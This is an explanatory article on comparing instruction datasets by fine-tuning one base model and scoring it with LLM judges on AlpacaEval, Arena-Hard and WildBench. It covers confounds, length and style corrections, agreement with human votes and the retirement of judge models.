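# Comparing Instruction Datasets by Fine-Tuning One Base Model on Each and Scoring It on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench

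## What the comparison measures

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with answers. Developers use it to train a language model that only continues text to do what a user asks. Researchers have released many such datasets since 2023, most of them written wholly or partly by language models. To support a new dataset, they usually train one copy of a model on it and other copies on rival datasets, give every copy the same requests, and have a strong language model pick the better answers. The requests often come from the public benchmarks AlpacaEval (805 requests), Arena-Hard (500) and WildBench (1,024).

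### Base models, fine-tuning and judges

The comparison starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different objective from following a user's instructions. For example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked two models how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model, repeated a phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

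That further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given instructions. One instruction in the Magpie dataset, for instance, reads "What does 'sdrawkcaB' mean?", and a suitable response would be "It is the word 'Backwards' written in reverse." For a dataset of N such pairs, with instructions xᵢ and responses yᵢ, SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

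L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the tokens before it, so its negative logarithm is a sum over tokens. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to that sum, and a token given 0.01 adds about 4.6. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of twelve datasets, computed the loss only on the response tokens. The model therefore learns to write the dataset's responses in the situations its instructions set up.

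The loss falls as the model's text comes to resemble the responses in the dataset, whether or not they are true or helpful. The model learns their length and tone along with their content. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, trained a model on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and noticed that the model's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, because text-davinci-003 wrote short ones.

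Open-ended answers used to need human scorers. Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003 and counted 90 wins for Alpaca and 89 for text-davinci-003. Zheng and colleagues studied a cheaper alternative, using a language model as a judge that reads a request and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, though it had some tendency to favour the first answer. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) still uses this method, with GPT-4.1-mini comparing fine-tuned models pair by pair and seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

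These comparisons usually don't score the base model. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the original LLaMA models on AlpacaEval because those models follow instructions poorly without special prompting. The results therefore rank the datasets against one another but don't show how much any dataset improved the base model.

### The experiment as a formula

The score of a dataset D can be written as

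S(D) = benchmark(train(base model, D, recipe))

The inner function returns a fine-tuned model. The recipe includes the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the number of examples per update. The outer function collects the fine-tuned model's answers to a fixed list of requests and has the judge compare them with reference answers from another model. It also contains a decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset of that name, used Llama-3-8B as the base model, two passes, 32 examples per update and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

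The difference S(D₁) − S(D₂) can be attributed to the data only if everything else in the formula is the same. The choice of base model alone can outweigh any difference between datasets. Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about seven billion parameters on the same mixture, and their win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval ranged from 23.5% for Pythia to 57.3% for LLaMA-2. The choice of reference answers matters about as much. In Xu and colleagues' table, one model trained on WildChat has a length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval's estimate of the win rate if both models wrote equally long answers) of 14.6% against GPT-4-Turbo and 34.9% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

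A score belongs to a dataset together with a training recipe, which includes settings such as learning rate and batch size. *TuneAhead* (2026), a study of how to predict fine-tuning results in advance, covers more than 1,300 dataset versions, each with several learning rates and batch sizes, and records a separate score for every combination. In *GenQA* (Chen, Qadri and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on a filtered UltraChat of about 200,000 conversations had a length-controlled win rate of 6.5% against GPT-4. In the Magpie paper, the same base model fine-tuned on a filtered UltraChat of 208,000 conversations reached 8.3%. The results differ by 1.8 points even though the setups are nominally almost the same. Many gaps between rival datasets are no larger, so subtracting scores from different papers is not a sound way to compare datasets.

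Even within one paper, "the same recipe" can mean the same number of passes over the data or the same number of updates, and these differ when datasets differ in size. At 32 conversations per update, two passes over 208,000 conversations take 13,000 updates, while two passes over the 6.47 million GenQA conversations in the Magpie comparison take about 404,000. A researcher could equalise the updates instead, but the model would then train on only a small part of the larger dataset.

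*OpenDataArena* (2025), a public ranking of instruction datasets, states that when the base model, training settings and evaluation are fixed, the dataset is the only variable, so differences in performance can be attributed to the data. This is right, but two datasets can differ in who wrote the instructions, who wrote the responses, the number and length of the pairs, and what filtering removed. A single score reflects the combined effect of these differences.

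### The public datasets

Logged conversations record what real users typed and what a chatbot replied. ShareGPT gathers ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by giving the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to collect the transcripts.

In model-written sets, a language model produces the instructions as well as the responses. Alpaca showed text-davinci-003 some of 175 human-written examples at a time and asked for more like them. Evol-Instruct, also known as WizardLM, has a model rewrite existing instructions into harder ones, and UltraChat consists of simulated conversations between two models. GenQA prompts a model to list dozens of topics, pick one and write a question that requires knowledge of it. Magpie gives a chat model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues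 by writing a plausible message.

Mixtures, such as OpenHermes and Tulu V2 Mix, combine material from existing datasets.

The sizes below come from the Magpie and GenQA papers.

| Dataset | Kind | Conversations | Total length | Response generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | logged | 112,000 | 201M tokens | ChatGPT |
| WildChat | logged | 652,000 | 852M tokens | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Alpaca | model-written | 52,000 | 3.5M tokens | text-davinci-003 |
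| Evol-Instruct | model-written | 143,000 | 68M tokens | ChatGPT |
| UltraChat (filtered) | model-written | 208,000 | 238M tokens | ChatGPT |
| GenQA | model-written | 11.1 million | 2.8B words | Gemini 1.0 Pro, some GPT-3.5 |
| Magpie-Air | model-written | 3 million | 1.28B tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Magpie-Pro | model-written | 1 million | 477M tokens | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| OpenHermes 1 | mixture | 243,000 | 72M tokens | several |
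| Tulu V2 Mix | mixture | 326,000 | 285M tokens | several |

The response generator is the model that wrote a dataset's answers. Even a logged dataset such as WildChat has one. People wrote its requests, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so a model fine-tuned on WildChat learns to write like them. How much larger one dataset is than another depends on whether you count conversations or tokens. Evol-Instruct has less than three times as many conversations as Alpaca but about nineteen times as many tokens.

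A dataset's name can also cover several versions. The WildChat in the table has 652,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues describe a release of about a million, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses a release of 4.8 million. That study found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period and kept only conversations from before September 2024. A developer can infer little from a 2024 score for "WildChat" about the results of training on the newest version. WildChat's makers also held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench. Those conversations are not in the training data, but the training and test requests come from the same pool of users.

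### Three questions for one table

A developer can use the scores to choose which released dataset to train on, even though the datasets differ in size and response generator. A developer who downloads UltraChat gets 208,000 simulated conversations with answers from ChatGPT. If the dataset scores highest because ChatGPT answers well, the developer still gets the better model. The scores are a useful guide only if the developer has a similar base model and enough budget to train on the larger datasets.

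Papers that introduce a dataset usually argue that their method of making data is better. Differences in dataset size or in the model that writes the answers are confounds for that claim, because they affect the score but aren't part of the method. Suppose one team uses a new method to write a million instructions and has a strong model answer them, while another uses an old method to write 50,000 and has a weaker model answer them. If the first dataset scores higher, the reason may be the new method, the stronger model or the twentyfold difference in size, and the old method might have scored higher with the same resources.

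Chen and colleagues tested GenQA both as released and cut down to the size of its rivals. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, judged against GPT-4's answers, the full GenQA scored 9.2% and WizardLM 7.1%, a lead of 2.1 points. With a GenQA subset matched to WizardLM in tokens, the lead shrank to 0.6 points. Matching did not reduce the lead over UltraChat, which was 2.7 points for the full release and 2.8 for the subset. The developer needs the full-release leads, but the matched leads are better for judging the method. Even the matched leads are confounded, because Gemini wrote most of GenQA's answers and OpenAI's models wrote those of its rivals. In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues controlled for both dataset size and the model that wrote the answers. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 100,000 pairs with Magpie and 100,000 with Self-Instruct, the older technique behind Alpaca, and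 the Magpie pairs gave clearly better results.

Comparing datasets at equal size can be unfair to methods whose advantage is low cost. Alpaca's data cost just under $500 in OpenAI fees, or nearly $10 per thousand pairs. The Magpie paper reports costs of $0.12 per thousand with the smaller Llama model and $1.10 with the larger. If a method yields many times more data for the same money, cutting its output to a rival's size discards part of that advantage. This is a reason to compare datasets at equal cost, which is a different experiment from comparing two releases that happen to differ in size.

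The narrowest question is which instructions, or which responses, are better. To compare responses, an experimenter has to keep the instructions the same and change only the responses. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) did this by giving fixed sets of 100,000 instructions to twenty response generators. On one set, with a base model of four billion parameters, GPT-4's responses led to a length-controlled win rate of 6.6% and those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 19.2%. If the two datasets had appeared in a table under different names, a reader could easily have attributed the gap to better instructions, even though the instructions were identical. To compare instructions, an experimenter has to use one response generator to answer both sets.

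### Why the comparison stops at SFT

Companies rarely deploy a model straight after SFT. After SFT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to push the fine-tuned model toward answers the reward model scores highly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still describes SFT followed by RL as common practice where a reliable reward model is available. Some developers add preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, most often using direct preference optimization (DPO).

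Dataset comparisons mostly leave these stages out. An instruction dataset is the input to SFT, whereas the later stages need preference data, a reward model or problems with checkable answers, each of which would also have to be held constant. In 2023, Wang and colleagues also said they studied only supervised training because open resources for RL were scarce. Cost is another reason. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned their first seven-billion-parameter model in three hours on eight graphics processors, for less than $100 at most cloud providers. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, used more than a million processor hours to take hundreds of models through SFT and RL.

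Their results suggest that the score after SFT can be a poor guide to the score after RL. Across runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. A model trained on the shortest examples also improved faster during SFT than one trained on a random selection, but scored significantly lower after RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal when they varied the SFT loss. On one small Qwen model, the variant with the best score after SFT had the worst score after identical RL.

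Both studies deal mainly with mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer, so the 43% doesn't estimate win rates in conversation. The reversals matter only to developers who plan to continue with RL after SFT, and they have reason to treat S(D) as a first filter. For reasoning tasks, Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result: the model's loss on held-out examples, and how often at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds.

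## How the three benchmarks turn answers into scores

The three benchmarks use different requests, allow the judge different verdicts and calculate scores from those verdicts differently, so their scores are on different scales. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on all three for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the base model in the Magpie and GenQA comparisons. The model has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and a win rate of 20.6% on Arena-Hard. On WildBench it scores 45.7 for the quality of its answers judged individually and −14.6 for how they compare with other models' answers.

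### AlpacaEval's win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval's 805 requests as representative of what people typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca. Most are short, and many are easy. More than half ask for information, such as the capital of Australia. Lin and colleagues found that over 20 requests are about recipes, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics.

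In the first version of the benchmark, text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers. In AlpacaEval 2 they come from GPT-4 Turbo, in the snapshot of November 2023 that OpenAI named gpt-4-1106-preview. The same snapshot is the judge. For each request x, it reads the reference answer and the fine-tuned model's answer in random order and returns a probability f(x) that the fine-tuned model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

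WR = 100 · (1/805) Σₓ f(x)

In AlpacaEval, a model gets about half a win when the judge has almost no preference between the two answers, and almost a whole win when the judge clearly prefers the model's answer. Papers that keep the default settings often list the judge as "weighted_alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo", the default configuration in Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval* package. A 50% win rate means the judge rates the model as good as the reference model, and swapping the two models' roles turns a 30% win rate into 70%.

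### The length-controlled win rate

The judge tends to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its score by writing more. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. A dataset could therefore score well mainly because its responses were wordy.

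The length-controlled win rate (LC) corrects for this. Dubois and colleagues obtain it by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. Because the reference model never changes, their formula simplifies to

p(x) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d(x)/s) + ψ · γ(x) )

Here p(x) is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the fine-tuned model's answer to request x. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability: zero becomes 0.5, and negative numbers become less than that. The other symbols have these meanings:

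- θ is the overall quality of the model compared with the reference model.
- d(x) is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh squeezes the ratio into the range from −1 to 1, so making an already very long answer longer has little further effect.
- φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
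- γ(x) measures how hard request x is for the reference model, and ψ measures how much the fine-tuned model's chances depend on that.

To get the LC, they drop the length term and average what is left:

LC = 100 · (1/805) Σₓ logistic( θ + ψ · γ(x) )

On the leaderboard of March 2024, for example, a Mistral model from the company Snorkel wrote answers of 2,616 characters on average, against 2,049 for the reference model. Its win rate was 34.9%, its length-controlled win rate (LC) was 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. The formula can produce such a loss on a request where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer and the difficulty term is zero. If θ is −0.85 and φ is 0.30, the length term is 0.30 × tanh(1), or about 0.23, and the predicted probability of a win is logistic(−0.85 + 0.23), or 0.35. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.85),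 or 0.30. These values of θ and φ are illustrative, but the difference matches the five points that the Snorkel model lost.

Models with short answers rise instead. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained twenty places. Alpaca-7B, which learned from text-davinci-003's short responses, rose from 2.6% to 5.9%.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ(x) once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. They also penalise large values of φ, because otherwise a developer could inflate a model's score by truncating some of its answers. To demonstrate this, they took a set of GPT-4 answers, kept the good ones that were about as long as the reference answers, and cut the rest to a few characters. The plain win rate of the resulting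 set was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the regression attributed the losses to the short answers' length and estimated an LC of 25.9%. With the penalty, it estimated 12.2%, still more than three times the plain win rate.

A milder form of this problem could arise in honest dataset comparisons. If a dataset teaches a model to answer almost everything briefly, the model will rarely write an answer as long as the reference answer, so the LC estimates its win rate at a length for which there is little evidence. Falcon-7B-Instruct's answers averaged only 478 characters, and the correction nearly doubled its score, from 2.1% to 4.0%. An LC is most trustworthy when the model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the reference answers.

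The correction removes much, but not all, of the effect of wordiness. Across prompts for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, it cut the relative spread of a model's scores from 25% to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo's LC still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the June 2023 GPT-4's from 21.6% to 33.8%. Some of this difference may be deserved, because a model prompted to be brief can leave out something useful. LC also adjusts only for length. AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* carries a warning that the measure may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs, which is a concern when comparing a dataset of GPT-4 responses with one from another response generator.

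### Arena-Hard's prompts and verdicts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) wanted harder requests for Arena-Hard. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, they started with 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, non-English requests and multi-turn conversations, and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each request a point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" got no points, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video got all seven. Li and colleagues discarded requests with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, then took two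 requests from each of 250 randomly chosen remaining topics.

The selection brought the ranking of models much closer to the one from human votes. Li and colleagues ranked twenty models on the chosen requests and on two random samples of 500 from the same website, then compared each ranking with the human one using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.95 for the chosen requests and 0.65 and 0.73 for the random samples.

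Arena-Hard is a technical benchmark. The released dataset, *arena hard auto v0.1*, includes a request for a folk melody in text-based music notation and a card-swapping puzzle to solve in C++. Lin and colleagues count over 57% of the tasks as coding and debugging. An instruction dataset with a lot of code should therefore help a model more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval.

The default judge is again gpt-4-1106-preview, but the reference answers come from GPT-4 (0314), the March 2023 version. The judge first writes its own solution to the request. It then compares the two answers and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for the first answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the second. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, the judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score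 more than a narrow one.

Li and colleagues convert the verdicts to a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. It gives each model m a strength βₘ and sets

P(m beats the reference model) = logistic( βₘ − β_ref )

A model has a 50% chance of beating one of equal strength, and a 73% chance if its strength is higher by 1. The published score is the model's probability of beating the reference model, as a percentage. Arena-Hard compares every model only with the reference model, so at this stage the fit does little more than recover each model's weighted share of wins.

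The weighting affects the result a good deal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* reports a score from 0 to 1 for each request, in steps of an eighth. On that scale the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.67, while Li and colleagues give the same model a win rate of 79.3%. The average is probably lower because a slight win earns only part of a point. Both numbers come from judgments on Arena-Hard, so it helps to check how an Arena-Hard score was calculated when it appears outside the original paper.

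Li and colleagues compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They randomly resample the verdicts, allowing repeats, and recompute the win rates 100 times. The interval is the range that covers 95% of the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a win rate of 20.6%, with an interval of 18.6% to 22.5%. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a win rate of 21.3%, with an interval of 19.4% to 23.5%, so the benchmark doesn't show which is better. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, which also matters when comparing datasets.

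### Style control

Arena-Hard's plain win rate has no correction for length or formatting. Li and colleagues later added an optional one by extending the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer wins) = logistic( β_first − β_second + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ )

The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in number of tokens and in the density of headers, bold text and lists. The weights w measure how much each difference affects the judge's verdict. The style-controlled score uses only the strengths β, as if both answers had the same style.

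Each z starts from a proportional difference, (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the values for the two answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term depends on the absolute difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases, so it would treat them alike.

To test the correction, Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions about style and scored each version with and without it.

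| Instruction to the model | Plain score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| no markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the plain score by nine points, and style control removed the whole gain. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the controlled score through length or markdown (the symbols that produce headers, bold text and lists). The table supports this, but it also suggests that the correction can go too far, because heavy markdown barely changed the plain score yet lowered the controlled score by nearly seven points. A dataset whose responses are full of headers and bullet points could get a lower controlled score for the same reason, even if the formatting did little to raise its plain score.

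AlpacaEval's length correction estimates the effect of length separately for each model. Arena-Hard's style correction uses the same four weights for all models, so a model's style-controlled score depends partly on which other models were in the fit.

### Arena-Hard 2.0

In spring 2025 LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, released a second version of Arena-Hard that replaced the prompts, the reference model and the judge. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, it has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and the judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The reference model is o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a table of published results, o3-mini scores exactly 50, which is the reference model's score by definition.

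Scores on versions 2.0 and 0.1 are not comparable, so a paper that cites "Arena-Hard" without a version number is ambiguous. The stronger reference model in version 2.0 also makes datasets harder to compare, because small fine-tuned models seldom beat it and their scores all cluster near zero. The weakest models already scored that low on version 0.1, where Llama-2-7B-Chat got 4.6 and Gemma-1.1-2B-IT got 3.4. In Wizwand's table, even Qwen3-32B, which is much larger than the models in most dataset comparisons, scores 44 against o3-mini.

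### WildBench's checklists and two scores

WildBench's 1,024 tasks come from conversations logged in WildChat. Lin and colleagues dropped toxic and non-English conversations, those with more than five turns, and requests that were very short, very long or nearly identical to others. They kept only the last conversation from each device so that a few busy users wouldn't dominate. Three models then rated each task's difficulty, and Lin and colleagues excluded the tasks that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 tasks from the rest, in the same mix of categories as WildChat, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

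WildBench's mix of tasks is less lopsided than that of AlpacaEval, which leans toward information requests, or Arena-Hard, which leans toward code. Its requests are also longer, averaging 979 characters, compared with 406 on Arena-Hard and 165 on AlpacaEval. Some tasks include up to four earlier turns of the conversation. A dataset of single questions and answers gives a model no practice at following such a history, and WildBench is the only one of the three benchmarks that can show the effect.

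Each task has its own checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and the team reviewed by hand. One user, for example, asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for that task covers whether the essay is long enough, whether its language is poetic and whether it includes the historical references. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the checklist with each answer it assesses. The checklists help slightly: when Lin and colleagues removed them, the correlation between the scores and human votes fell by 0.02.

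WB-Score rates each answer on its own. The judge notes the answer's strengths and weaknesses and gives it a mark S from 1 to 10, where 5 means borderline acceptable. The benchmark then rescales the mark to (S − 5) × 2 and averages over the tasks. The leaderboard shows ten times this average, so Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 45.7 corresponds to an average mark of about 7.3. The rescaling widens the gaps between models' scores. In Lin and colleagues' table, GPT-4o's top score of 65.3 and Gemma-2B's bottom score of 6.2 correspond to average marks of 8.3 and 5.3. WB-Score uses no reference model, so small models can't all score near zero just because they are compared with a strong opponent.

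WB-Reward compares a model's answer with a reference model's answer. The model gets 100 points if its answer is much better, 50 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −50 if it is slightly worse and −100 if it is much worse. Lin and colleagues use three reference models of different strength and average the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores −49.8 against GPT-4 Turbo, −9.7 against Claude 3 Haiku and 15.7 against Llama-2-70B-Chat, which averages to −14.6. The weaker references are useful for fine-tuned models of modest size, which lose to GPT-4 Turbo on most tasks whatever their training data.

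WildBench's rule against wordiness applies to WB-Reward and is much simpler than a regression. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the other, the result becomes a tie. With K at 500, a slight win over a 2,000-character answer scores 0 if the winning answer has 2,600 characters, but 50 if it has 2,400. A decisive win always counts in full. The rule also applies to the reference answers, so a concise model's slight losses to much longer reference answers become ties.

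Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and found that 500 matched human votes best, but the rule improved the match only slightly. Across fourteen models, the Pearson correlation, which also accounts for the size of the gaps between scores, was 0.976 with the rule and 0.973 without it. Users can change K or switch the rule off, as Lin and colleagues did for their main table. Two WB-Rewards are comparable only if they use the same setting.

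Scoring a single answer also costs less than comparing two. Lin and colleagues put WB-Score at about $5 per model and WB-Reward at three to four times as much. For this reason, *WB ELO* describes a later rating, WB-Elo, that uses WB-Scores to infer the results of head-to-head comparisons. Running those comparisons for all pairs of 50 models would have cost about $18,000, compared with $250 for the scores.

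### Agreement with human votes

The makers of each benchmark checked it against Chatbot Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score's ranking of the models and a ranking based on these votes. "Hard" means the ranking uses only votes on difficult English requests.

| Score | Human ranking | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, WR | all votes | 38 | 0.94 |
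| AlpacaEval 2, LC | all votes | 38 | 0.98 |
| Arena-Hard | English | 20 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | hard | 20 | 0.97 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | hard, style-controlled | 20 | 0.99 |
| WB-Score | hard | 14 | 0.94 |
| WB-Reward, no length rule | hard | 14 | 0.98 |

These correlations are high, but each depends on the choice of models and votes. Li and colleagues advertise a correlation of 98.6%, which holds only when they apply style control to both the benchmark and the votes. Against the ordinary English ranking, it is 93.2%. Lin and colleagues claim that WB-Score beats the other benchmarks, based on the Pearson correlation among just six top models. Across all fourteen models, WB-Score's correlation is 0.940, slightly below the 0.951 for AlpacaEval's LC.

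The LC's correlation with human votes was 0.98 in Dubois and colleagues' test, 0.92 in Lin and colleagues', and between 0.88 and 0.92 in Li and colleagues', depending on which votes were used. Among Lin and colleagues' fourteen models, the plain win rate had a higher correlation than the LC, at 0.96. Dubois and colleagues found a higher correlation for the LC, but the difference had a p-value of 0.07, short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence that the LC resists padding is stronger than the evidence that it agrees with people better than the plain win rate does.

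All of these tests cover models of very different ability. The Allen Institute for AI's *WildBench* repository lists the fourteen models in its comparison, which range from Gemma-2B, with an Arena rating of 980, to GPT-4 Turbo, with 1,251. Under the formula behind such ratings, a model that leads by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Gemma-2B about 83% of the time. Almost any sensible test will put these two in the right order, and pairs like them raise the correlation. A dataset comparison has no such pairs, because the fine-tuned models share a base model and differ by much less.

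Lin and colleagues' table contains six models whose ratings lie within 15 points of one another, so people would prefer the highest-rated of the six over the lowest-rated only about 52% of the time.

| Model | Arena rating | Arena-Hard | WB-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 1,114 | 23.4 | −18.8 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 1,111 | 23.0 | −11.9 |
| Command-R | 1,106 | 17.0 | −16.0 |
| DBRX-Instruct | 1,106 | 23.9 | −21.6 |
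| GPT-3.5-Turbo (0125) | 1,105 | 23.3 | −33.5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1,099 | 15.0 | −25.4 |

Voters found these models almost equally good, but their WB-Rewards differ by up to 22 points and their Arena-Hard scores by up to 9. The benchmarks also rank the models differently, with GPT-3.5-Turbo last of the six on WildBench but within a point of first on Arena-Hard. Readers would take gaps like these in a table of instruction datasets for clear differences in quality. The leads at issue in the GenQA comparison were only 0.6 to 2.8 points of LC.

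Further training can also raise a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another. One version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had extra training with SimPO, a form of preference optimization. It has an LC of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, ten points above Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. The larger model leads by 41.1 to 33.8 on Arena-Hard and by 60.4 to 53.9 on WB-Score. Lin and colleagues attribute the small model's lead on AlpacaEval to the benchmark's easy tasks and its judging prompt, but they note that the small model matches the large one on information and creative tasks.

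The benchmarks may still rank versions of one small model correctly, but the published correlations don't test this. Li and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty and also reported how often a benchmark separates two models, meaning that the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87% of pairs among its twenty models, and AlpacaEval's LC separated 83%. The share would almost certainly be lower among models as similar as those in a dataset comparison.

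### The retirement of the judges

Researchers can no longer rerun AlpacaEval 2 or the first Arena-Hard with their original judge through OpenAI's standard service. Both used gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists as shut down on 26 March 2026. The page also gives a second date for the model, 23 October 2026. A user replying to a *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum reported that the model had already gone in March, and both dates have now passed. OpenAI also set the October date for the last GPT-4 Turbo snapshot on its list, which leaves WildBench without its original judge.

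OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, one of Arena-Hard 2.0's judges, on 14 January 2027. The company sometimes offers customers dedicated capacity for a retired model, so access may still be possible, but few dataset researchers are likely to arrange it.

Retiring a reference model does less harm than retiring a judge, because only the verdicts have to come from a live model. GPT-4 (0314) also shut down in March, and o3-mini was scheduled to shut down in October, but Arena-Hard's repository includes saved answers that a new judge can use.

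Old code may also keep running with a different judge without showing an error message. The automation platform Make told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that requests for the retired GPT-4 models would go to GPT-4.1 automatically and that the old name might still appear in the menu. A researcher who calls a judge through such a service could publish scores that name the wrong judge model.

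The benchmarks have changed little since their release. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the latest official AlpacaEval leaderboard to 27 December 2024, and Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page, which tracks code activity, labels the project stale. The files in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection date from spring 2025. Lin and colleagues planned regular updates to WildBench, but its repository still presents version 2, from May 2024.

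Changing the judge changes the scores by an amount that depends on which judge is used. Dubois and colleagues scored the same answers with three judges, which all ranked the models in the same order. But the June 2023 GPT-4 received an LC win rate of 30.2% from GPT-4 Turbo, 20.5% from Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% from Mistral Large. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 15.1 when Claude 3 Opus was, and 2.0 when Mistral Large was. Lin and colleagues also found that changing the judge hardly affected WildBench's ranking.

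Model rankings on Arena-Hard also changed with the judge. In Li and colleagues' tests, their correlation with human votes was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama-3-70B. The ranked models were again very different from one another, and fine-tuned versions of one base model would probably change places more easily.

Comparisons within a 2024 paper are as valid as they were then, because one judge scored all the models. But if researchers in 2026 fine-tune a model on a new dataset, score it with a current judge, and copy the rival models' scores from the Magpie paper, the difference mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the judge, and the judge's effect can easily be larger. They need to have the new judge score the rivals' answers too, either from saved files or by running the fine-tuned models again. This is cheap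 compared with training, since a full evaluation in 2024 cost about $10 per model on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard.

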